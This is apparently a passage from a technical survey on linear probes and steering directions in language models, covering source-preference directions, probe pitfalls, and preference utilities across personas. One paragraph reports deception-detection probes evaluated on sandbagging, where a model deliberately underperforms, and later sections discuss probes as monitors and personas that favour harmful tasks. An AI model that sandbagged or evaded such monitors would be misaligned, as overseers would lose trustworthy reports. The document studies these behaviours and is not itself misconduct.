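"Artifact" is too strong for Claude and the LLaVA models, which kept their preference in both orders and on both datasets. However, Claude's source effect favored the picture by 2.3 on ConflictQA and by only about 0.2 on NQ-Swap. Models also respond to reliability fairly consistently when the form of the input varies. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an experiment that gave nine models the same stimulus as an image and as text and blurred only the image. Many, but not all, of the models gave the blurred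 image less weight, roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

Some models prefer the same source even when the order of the sources changes. Others mostly prefer whichever source is in a particular position, which looks like a source preference if the layout is fixed. A researcher can't tell which kind of model a direction comes from without running both orders.

### Saved notes or plain context

The words that introduce facts in a prompt can change what a direction does, even when the facts and their position stay the same. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that save facts from earlier conversations and insert them into later prompts. Although this is called "agent memory", the saved facts are a supplied passage that can conflict with what the model learned in training.

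The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt for Qwen3-8B. One listed the facts under the heading "MEMORY:", with the system prompt of mem0, a widely used memory program. The other gave the same facts as a plain block of context. For each framing, they measured ten features in the late layers and computed

d = ½(z_correct + z_wrong) − z_none

where z is the average activation with a correct fact, with a wrong fact, and with no fact in the prompt. They then added d to prompts containing a wrong fact and recorded the change in the answer margin, which is positive for the supplied answer:

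| Direction fitted on | Change on "MEMORY:" prompts | Change on plain-context prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "MEMORY:" prompts | −2.30 | +1.02 |
| Plain-context prompts | −0.02 | +0.32 |

The direction from the "MEMORY:" prompts had a large effect on those prompts and the opposite effect on plain context. The direction from plain context had little effect anywhere. Yet the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.736, so a fairly high similarity doesn't guarantee a similar effect. Two directions from separate halves of the "MEMORY:" data had a similarity of 0.942, so noise explains only a small part of the difference between the framings.

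The signs are confusing. Mao and colleagues call +1.02 the wrong sign because it is opposite in sign to −2.30. But they define the direction as prompts with notes minus prompts without, so adding it should increase reliance on the notes, which makes −2.30 the unexpected result. In a related experiment in the same paper, adding such a direction at the same strength raised the 8B model's margin by 0.10. In the 14B model, adding it raised the margin by 0.30 and subtracting it lowered the margin by 0.43, as expected. In the 4B model, both adding and subtracting it lowered the margin by about 0.4. The transfer test is good evidence that the effect depends on the framing, but poor evidence about which way the direction points. Because the direction contrasts prompts with and without notes, it may also encode the mere presence of a passage, as most of Lou and colleagues' direction toward memory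 seems to.

### Earlier warnings

Researchers who looked for directions that mark true statements ran into surface features several years ago. One method, contrast-consistent search, tries to find such a direction without any labels. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimize

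[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss of contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains a comma and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. The proof shows only that such a probe exists, not that training finds it, so they also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the methods had previously sorted well into positive and negative. On the 70-billion-parameter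 model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Two other unsupervised methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some of them perfectly.

The methods also picked up a more realistic distraction. When the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, they predicted Alice's opinion. With an instruction-trained model, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states.

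Later methods have not removed the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on pairs of poems in which the better poem was arbitrarily defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task made the sun prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods on classifying political statements as factually correct or incorrect. All but one made predictions that agreed more with the statements' political leaning than with their accuracy.

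In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) compared harmful statements with their negations in 16 models, then, as a control, replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". If a probe responds only to the extra word, its scores should stay the same. The scores got worse in models whose hidden states had consistently separated harmful from safe statements, but not in the other models. This suggests that the probes in the first group depended on the negation itself.

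Labels reduce the problem, because a supervised probe has to fit them and can't pick up a feature just because it is the most prominent. But the option-letter example shows that labels don't eliminate the problem. Balancing the letters also doesn't guarantee that steering works equally well for both. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) fitted directions for 40 behaviors and traits in two chat models, using questions with options A and B. They randomized which letter stood for the target behavior and, where the answers were "Yes" and "No", which letter stood for each. For each question, they measured how much the logit difference between the options changed with steering strength.

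For several behaviors, steering shifted the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. The letter of the target answer often predicted which ones, since some directions worked better when it was A and others when it was B, despite the balanced training data. Suppose steering raises the margin by 3 when the text's answer is A and lowers it by 1 when it is B, with half the items in each group. The average effect is +1, which looks like modest success, and only separate results for each letter would show that steering lowers the margin on half the items.

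Tan and colleagues also changed the system and user prompts after fitting. The directions usually still worked, but less well, and they transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because steering is often meant to produce behavior the model doesn't already show. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* has since looked for the causes of such failures in the geometry of the hidden states.

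### When the likelier answer wins

A direction can also pick up the probability the model gives to the answer itself, even when the answer letters are balanced. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones in four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. They used one training set where the model always gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and another where the order was reversed. The labels marked the correct answer in both sets, and they averaged the probabilities over different option orders.

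On the same test questions, the first kind of probe chose the correct answer more often than a baseline that picked the answer with the highest average log probability, and the second kind chose it less often. This held for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Another set of probes was trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model gave a higher probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still picked the correct answer to 78% of the science questions in one benchmark. Probes trained to rank answers by probability without that restriction reached at most 79%, and the baseline reached 50%.

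Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with steering in the one model they tested. They built a vector by subtracting the hidden states for wrong answers from those for correct ones. Adding it favored whichever answer was already likelier, even if that answer was wrong, so the vector behaved more like one for the model's existing leaning than one for correctness.

Their experiments did not involve conflicting sources, but a preference direction could fail in the same way. In the MC2 question about trees that are white in the photograph and green in the passage, the passage's answer, green, is also the more likely one before the model is given either source. If most training items are like this, the direction may represent "give the expected answer". Swapping the colors, so that the trees are green in the photograph and white in the passage, would reveal this.

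### A test for each feature

Crossing the source order, the option letters and the assignment of answers to sources gives eight versions of each item. Using only some of them can leave features correlated even when each is balanced overall, for example if the image comes last only when the text's answer is A. Even with all eight, the model's choices can leave the groups unbalanced. Taking the difference in means within each version and averaging the eight differences avoids this, provided the model sometimes follows each source in every version.

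Researchers need a held-out test for features they can't cross. Evidence strength can also be mistaken for a preference, so they need to match samples on it or run a regression on the single-source margins.

| Surface feature | How it can pass for a source preference | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Source order | The image always comes last, so following the image means following the last input | Fit the direction in one order, then read and steer with it in the other |
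| Option letter | The text's answer is usually A | Test on items where the text's answer is always B, and report steering effects separately for each letter |
| Answer word | The text usually supports the more expected answer | Exchange the answers between the sources, and hold out whole answer pairs such as gray and blue |
| Passage presence | Only one of the two groups has a passage in the prompt | Put a passage in every prompt, or compare the direction with ones fitted on irrelevant and supporting passages |
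| Instruction wording | The two groups contain different instructions or headings | Test on instructions that share no key words with the originals, and on prompts with no instruction |
| Fluency | The model rejects a passage because a swapped name makes it read oddly | Weaken the passage's support for its answer while keeping it fluent, as Barua and colleagues did |
| Length | One source's passages or answers are consistently longer | Test on pairs of nearly equal length, such as those in NQ-Swap, with answers that have the same number of tokens |

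## What a linear probe cannot show

Balancing the data removes shortcuts, but it can also leave a linear probe with nothing to read. In the earlier sky example, the source was the product of two entries, so no weighted sum of them could predict it. Option letters can cause the same problem. Suppose a hidden state holds only two numbers, c for the model's choice and t for the text's answer, each +1 for option A and −1 for option B:

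| Model's choice (c) | Text's answer (t) | Source followed |
|---|---|---|
| A (+1) | A (+1) | Text |
| B (−1) | B (−1) | Text |
| A (+1) | B (−1) | Image |
| B (−1) | A (+1) | Image |

If the four cases are equally common, the average hidden state is (0, 0) in both groups, so the difference in means is zero. The slope of the logistic regression loss at zero weights is proportional to that difference, so it is zero too. Since the loss is convex, zero weights minimize it. Any weighted sum ac + bt gives text-following items scores of ±(a + b) and image-following items scores of ±(a − b). Both sets are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Accuracy is less reliable here, because a cutoff that separates the A–A case from the other three is right 75% of the time but only picks out one combination of letters.

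The behavior still determines the source completely, as the table shows. When a probe's accuracy falls to chance after balancing, the probe may have been relying on a shortcut, or the model may encode the two letters but not whether they match.

A small neural network trained as a probe could learn the product c × t and reach 100%, and so could a linear probe if a researcher added the product as a third entry. Either result would show that the hidden state contains both letters, but not that the model compares them, because the probe may be doing the comparison itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if hidden states preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A useful baseline is to train one linear probe for c and another for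 t and multiply their outputs. If a nonlinear probe does no better than this baseline, it has probably just learned to multiply c and t.

Steering can help test whether a model holds more than a pair of answers to compare. In the two-number state, increasing c pushes the model toward option A, which is the text's answer in half the items and the image's in the other half, so no fixed change to c makes the model follow the text more often overall. Minder and colleagues' direction, however, switched Llama-3.1-8B between memory and context across many different answers, so that model seems to hold more than such a pair.

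Probes have also failed on hidden states that could be used to improve a model's accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took hidden states from two models' step-by-step reasoning and patched each one into a run where the model had to answer directly. They trained probes to predict which patches would produce the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on a causal-judgment task, the AUROC was only 0.52. But when they computed a direction for each question from the same states and rotated the hidden state onto it, accuracy rose from 56% to 86%.

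### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because of what it learned in its own training. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same probes on those labels. ELMo cannot have learned the random labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing which label goes with which word. They call this a control task, and define

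selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have done nearly as well by memorizing words. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read from that layer. Plotting the accuracy of preference probes across layers could be misleading in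 the same way.

For conflict samples, the random labels must be tied to something that recurs across items. A researcher could randomly label each answer pair, such as gray and blue, "text" or "image" and use that label for every item with the pair. A probe that learns these labels well could also have learned which source the model usually follows for each pair. Giving every item its own random label checks the data split. Accuracy on held-out items should then be about 50%, and a higher figure suggests that versions of the same item are on both sides of the split.

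High selectivity helps to rule out memorization, but it doesn't rule out that the probe is reading a surface feature. In unbalanced data, a probe that reads the option letter would score well on the real labels and poorly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

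Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language, because the best possible model for one is a pure memorizer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Hidden states do contain the identity of each word, so a high control score isn't due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to encode the labels given the hidden states, which penalizes a probe for complexity as well as for errors.

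### A classifier's weights are not the feature

Suppose the first entry of a hidden state mixes the source preference s with something unrelated, n, such as the length of the passage, while the second entry contains only n:

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

Here s is +1 when the model follows the text and −1 when it follows the image. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second entry carries no information about the preference, but its weight is as large as the first's because the classifier uses it to cancel the passage length. The difference in means is (2, 0), which correctly points along the first entry alone.

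Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example for brain recordings, with a disturbance such as a heartbeat in place of passage length. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, which shows where the signal appears in the data. For a single probe with weights w, the pattern is

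a = Σ_x w / Var(w · x)

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If n is independent of s and has variance σ², then

Σ_x w = (1 + σ² − σ², σ² − σ²) = (1, 0)

The correction recovers the direction of the difference in means by computing the covariance between each entry of the hidden state and the probe's score.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found the same gap in language models. Because their probes' weights did not point along the difference between the two groups, they built their directions from the groups' average hidden states instead.

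The distinction also affects steering. Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), turns an image-following state into a text-following one by raising s by 2, and it leaves n unchanged. Adding the classifier's weights, (1, −1), also raises x₁ − x₂ by 2, but it lowers n by 1, so the result is a hidden state for a shorter passage. Because the classifier's vector is shorter (1.41 against 2), it could look more efficient in a comparison that only matched vector lengths.

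Sadeghi and Becker avoided that problem by comparing directions at the same level of side effects, which they measured as the change in a model's predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matched texts.

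### Removing a direction

If a model uses a piece of information, removing it should change the model's output. Projecting out one probe's directions is rarely enough to remove it, because another probe can often find the same information in the directions that remain. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a linear probe, removes its directions, and repeats this with a new probe on what is left until the probes do no better than guessing the most common label. The paper applies this method to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

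| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily find the starts and ends of phrases, but removing this information did no harm. Part of speech mattered much more, since removing it did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence because it involved removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, which destroys nearly everything, whichever directions one chooses.

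These predictions were also unusually easy, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly after all.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, identified a deeper problem. They proved that a probe may use an irrelevant feature even when the right one is enough for perfect accuracy. Many probes look for the boundary that stays as far as possible from the closest items on either side, and an irrelevant feature can increase that distance. For example, suppose one entry tracks the source and another tracks whether the model will answer yes or no:

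| Source entry (positive = text) | Answer entry (positive = yes) | Hidden state after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | −1 | (2, −2) |
| −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| −3 | 1 | (−2, 2) |

The four kinds of item are equally common, so "yes" goes with each source half the time. A probe that uses only the source entry classifies every item correctly, but the closest items are at distance 1 from its boundary. If a probe weights both entries equally, every item is at distance 1.41, so a probe that maximizes the distance to the closest items will use equal weights.

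Removing that probe's direction gives the last column. Half the items have lost both features, while the source is still perfectly readable in the other half. If the model's output depends only on the answer entry, its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, assuming it guesses on the items that lost both features. Someone running an amnesic test would wrongly conclude that the model had been using the source. A second round of removal would erase everything. The difference in means is (4, 0), so removing that direction instead would delete the source and leave the answer intact.

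Kumar and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. On synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation between the concept and the task, even when there was none. On MultiNLI, where the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance unless the concept and the task were uncorrelated. Balancing the data to remove the correlation therefore helps, but it isn't always enough. Stopping early can also leave the classifier relying on the concept more than it did at the start, as happened after several rounds of removal in one synthetic test.

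Removal can also be incomplete. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied a reasoning task whose correct label depends on exactly two features. In one model, removing both features left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing the directions that predicted the correct label lowered that model's accuracy from 79.8% to 78.2%, but lowered another model's by 16.5 points. The researchers suspect that the hidden states contain many redundant copies of the information, and that the method removes too few directions when a label has only two or three values. The label "follows the text" has two values, so a null result for a preference direction could also come from removing too few directions. The researchers suggest also running the reverse test, which keeps only the probes' directions and measures how quickly the model's accuracy recovers.

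A probe's score and a model's next word can also depend on largely different features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traced which features in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Removing those that contributed only to the token changed it every time and left the score at 101.8. Some of this separation comes from the design, because neither test removed the features that contributed to both. Removing those shared features lowered the score by 66 and changed the token in 38% of cases.

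### Accurate probes that miss the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect a concept that is absent from its training images. They first trained an ordinary probe to detect a concept, such as horses, in the hidden states of an image classifier. They then trained a second probe to separate images without horses that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing horses from other images without horses. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second kind of probe detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

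The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. That is plausible, but they used the first probe to select the false positives rather than picking images at random, so some similarity between the directions is inevitable. A cow may also trigger a horse probe because it has four legs and a long face, which are closer to the concept of a horse than a grass background is.

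The same test would work for source preference. A researcher could collect image-following items that a probe misclassified as text-following and train a second probe to separate them from other image-following items. If the second probe predicts text-following nearly as well as the first, most of the first probe's accuracy may come from something other than the preference.

A probe can also find a direction that works only on its training data, even though a better one exists. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. The probes reached an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The hidden states contained the information, since probes trained on sandbagging data reached 0.869.

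They then limited the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. With 14 well-chosen components, a probe trained only on role-playing data reached an AUROC of 0.832 on sandbagging. Choosing those components required labeled sandbagging examples, so a user without such examples could not expect the same result. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any sandbagging data, the AUROC was 0.662. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full hidden state.

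If a preference probe fails on a new kind of conflict, the model may still have a general preference. Several directions may have fit the training data equally well, and the probe may have learned one that doesn't carry over to the new conflict. Accuracy on held-out items from the same dataset is weak evidence of which direction the probe found.

### Preferences that need more than one direction

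A single direction is too restrictive for three sources. If text, image and audio lie at +1, 0 and −1 along a line, a hidden state moved from audio to text always passes through image. Yan and colleagues use three weight vectors, which avoid this because their differences can span a plane.

Even a choice between two sources may involve different directions in different settings. Mao and colleagues found a direction that had opposite effects on saved notes and plain context. But finding many directions that predict the same label doesn't prove the model represents the label in many dimensions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions to stop probes from detecting the start of a phrase, and many of those directions may have represented other features that often occur with phrase starts, such as the kind of word.

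Mehrafarin and Konstas found that one direction per task was enough to predict which patches would work, but not to improve the models' accuracy. Their probes, one for each task, had an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B. Rotating the hidden state onto a direction computed for each question raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. When they averaged these directions over each task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without the intervention.

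These results don't necessarily mean that every question needs its own method of reasoning. Each direction came from hidden states that had already produced the correct answer, so it may largely contain that answer. Averaging over questions would then cancel the answers and leave little behind. A preference direction fitted to a single conflict sample would have the same problem.

In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) studied how conflicts between context and memory change the length and angle of a model's hidden state. They gave three models questions that the models could answer correctly, added misleading statements, and kept the cases where the model switched to the false answer. They then measured how the last token's hidden state had changed. The misleading statement could make the hidden state longer, in which case normalization would shrink the part that supports the correct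 answer, or it could turn the hidden state away from that answer.

| Model | Length without conflict ÷ length with conflict | Cosine between the change and the correct answer's unembedding vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.01 | −0.115 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | −0.060 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | −0.146 |

Only Llama's hidden states got longer, and a length ratio of 0.978 would reduce the correct answer's logit by about 2%, far less than the researchers observed, so a change in angle better explains the drop in all three models. Because the cosines are close to zero, Zhang and Lin conclude that the context pushes the hidden state sideways and leaves the model's knowledge intact.

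The evidence for that last step is weak. Random vectors with this many dimensions usually have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so all three cosines are more negative than expected by chance. Even a small negative cosine can lower a logit substantially if the change is large. Zhang and Lin also found that the cosine explained 90% of the variation in the logit drop for Qwen and 87% for GLM. But a strong relationship is expected, because a logit is computed from the angle between the hidden state and the unembedding vector.

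The study also doesn't establish how many directions represent a preference. It compares each change with the vector for one correct answer, and a preference direction shared across questions could be perpendicular to all such vectors. Measuring how similar the changes are across questions would test this more directly. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) combines linear separability with a spectral analysis of how the hidden states are organized. It reports the same ordering of conflict types in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

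### Where linear probes are enough

Linear probes remain a sensible first choice. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per reading, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion to process one token. The model has already computed the hidden state, so monitoring adds very little computation. A linear probe also has less capacity to compute the label itself, as Hewitt and Liang showed by comparing the selectivity of linear probes with that of larger networks.

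Regularization, which penalizes large weights, is still necessary when samples are scarce. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained unregularized probes on 100 images per concept. The training data were perfectly separable for all 148 concepts, but average test accuracy was only 81%. Limiting a probe to fewer directions can also help, as it did for Hewitt and Liang.

Probes can transfer from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker translated them between three models with a linear map fitted on neutral text, and the translated probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Differences in means kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs.

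Haufe and colleagues compare two uses of brain recordings. A device that lets a paralyzed patient communicate has to decode the patient's intention accurately, and it doesn't matter which channels it uses to cancel noise. But a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the activity comes from. Like the communication device, a monitor for source preference only has to decode accurately, so its weights don't have to mean anything on their own.

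## Directions for what a model would rather do

A model that follows a photograph over a passage shows a preference only in a weak sense, because it is choosing which source to answer from. Researchers have also given models choices between tasks and between states of the world, where "the model prefers A" is closer to its ordinary meaning. They look for a direction in the hidden states that tracks how strongly the model favors an option, whatever the option is.

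### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They asked in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favors it. The utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², which gives

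P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a gap of 1 into 0.84.

Suppose a math problem has a mean utility of 1.0, a story 0.3 and a phishing email −1.2, each with a variance of 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. The model should choose the math problem over the story with probability Φ(0.7) = 0.76, the story over the phishing email with probability Φ(1.5) = 0.93, and the math problem over the phishing email with probability Φ(2.2) = 0.99. With these variances, the first two probabilities determine the third. If the model chose the math problem over the phishing email only 60% of the time, no three means would fit all three probabilities. Erratic choices about the phishing email would give it a larger variance. If that variance were 3.5, the probability of choosing the story over the email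 would fall to 0.77, and that of choosing the math problem over the email would fall to 0.86.

Adding a constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the utilities don't show whether the model would rather do a task than do nothing. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), an assessment of the evidence for good and bad states in language models, describes a study that estimated a zero point to address this.

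In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between tasks. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes the prompt, which requires the model to choose one of two tasks and complete it, so the model acts on its choice instead of just stating it. The tasks include everyday requests, competition math and harmful requests. In the earlier report, each of 10,000 tasks appeared in about 15 comparisons, and three repeat runs gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Gemma strongly favored math and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

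These preferences are stable under one way of measuring them. According to *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), researchers have checked whether each type of preference measurement is consistent with itself, but have not compared different types on the same outcomes and models.

### Predicting utility from a single task

The probe's input contains no choice. Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task on its own, as an ordinary request, and recorded the hidden state at the end of the user's message. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights:

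û = w · h + b

Here û is the predicted utility. The prompt contains only one task, so the probe cannot rely on option letters or task order.

In the earlier report, the predictions for Gemma correlated at 0.86 with the utilities of new tasks and at 0.82 when the tasks came from topics left out of training. The paper updates these figures to 0.867 and 0.834, and reports 0.943 and 0.872 for Qwen. The test on new topics rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe has only learned that Gemma likes math, but the probe could still be relying on properties that tasks share across topics, such as difficulty, length or harmfulness.

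A probe on text embeddings from a separate model shows roughly how much such properties explain. In the earlier report, embeddings from a model with 22 million parameters gave a correlation of 0.35 on new topics. A reader objected that this baseline was unfairly weak, and embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well as the hidden states of Gemma before its chat training, which had reached 0.63. The paper uses the larger embedding model, and the probe on Gemma's own hidden states still does better, especially on new topics. But much of the utility can be predicted from the text. Probes on Gemma's hidden states already reach about 0.6 on new tasks after two of its 62 layers.

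### Reversing a liking

The earlier report kept each task the same but added statements such as "You hate cheese" to the prompt. It used eight subjects, with a positive and a negative version of the statement for each. For tasks about the named subject, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. Topic, difficulty and harmfulness can't explain this result, because they are the same under both versions.

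The sentiment of the prompt alone could change the score, if a word like "hate" lowers the score of whatever follows. Gilg and colleagues addressed this with pairs of prompts that each contain one liking and one dislike, so their overall sentiment is similar. One prompt was "You love cheese; you find math tedious", and its counterpart reversed the two. Across 48 such prompts, the changes in score and choice correlated at 0.88. In a simpler version, where the prompt expressed a view of cheese and the task was a math problem about cheese, the correlation was 0.86.

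Gilg and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe reads how the model itself resolves the conflict. That may be too strong, because the earlier report defines a relevant task as any that matches either the subject or the task type, and there is no conflict to resolve when only one of them matches.

The most controlled test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, so that the character was either "fascinated by TED talks on AI" or found them "painfully dull". In comparisons between such versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so shared words between the biography and the task can't explain the result alone. A narrower form of sentiment could still explain it, because a direction that tracks whether the preceding text describes a task's subject favorably would pass this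 test even if the model had no preference.

### Personas that choose against the assistant

Gilg and colleagues prompted the model to play six characters, or personas, with different tastes, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and a cruel persona called Damien Kross. Kross's utilities correlated negatively with those of the default assistant.

A probe was trained on each of the seven personas, counting the assistant, and tested on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the new persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did. The scores therefore shift with the persona. But this test is easy to pass when two personas have opposite tastes. If their utilities correlate at −0.15, a probe whose predictions have zero correlation with the new persona's utilities will pass.

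Another of the paper's results, from the 30 combinations that exclude the assistant, is less favorable. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona the model was playing, but 0.67 with those of the persona used to train the probe, so much of a task's score stays the same when the persona changes.

The probes may still partly track task difficulty. Of the seven probes, the slacker's best predicted the slacker's own choices but transferred worst to the other characters. The slacker is prompted to prefer quick, easy tasks, so this probe may mostly measure how much work a task takes, which matters less to the other characters.

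The results for harmfulness are also mixed. The assistant's probe normally scores harmful requests lower than harmless rewrites. When Gemma played Kross, this order reversed at the end of a reply the researchers had written for the model. At the end of the user's message, where they had trained the probe, the gap only shrank toward zero. In Qwen, the gap shrank at both positions but did not reverse. The results therefore clearly rule out a fixed response to harmfulness only for Gemma's replies.

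The claim about personas has changed. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 when it applied the assistant's probe to Kross. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* replaces that result with a broader set of comparisons. Its conference abstract called the representation "largely shared across personas", but the October 2026 version says only that some preference information transfers.

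Probes transfer less reliably to characters created by training than to those created by a prompt. For all 11 characters fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe did better than the correlation between utilities when the researchers used the best layer for each character. But for a sadist fine-tuned from Qwen-3.5-122B, there was almost no transfer, with correlations of −0.10 from assistant to sadist and 0.05 from sadist to assistant.

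### Steering the choice

To test whether the direction affects choices, the researchers added it to the hidden states over one task's text and subtracted it from those over the other's. In the earlier report, this changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points on pairs where Gemma was already undecided. A random direction had almost no effect. In the paper, which supersedes this figure, the probability of choosing the favored task ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, depending on the sign and strength of the steering.

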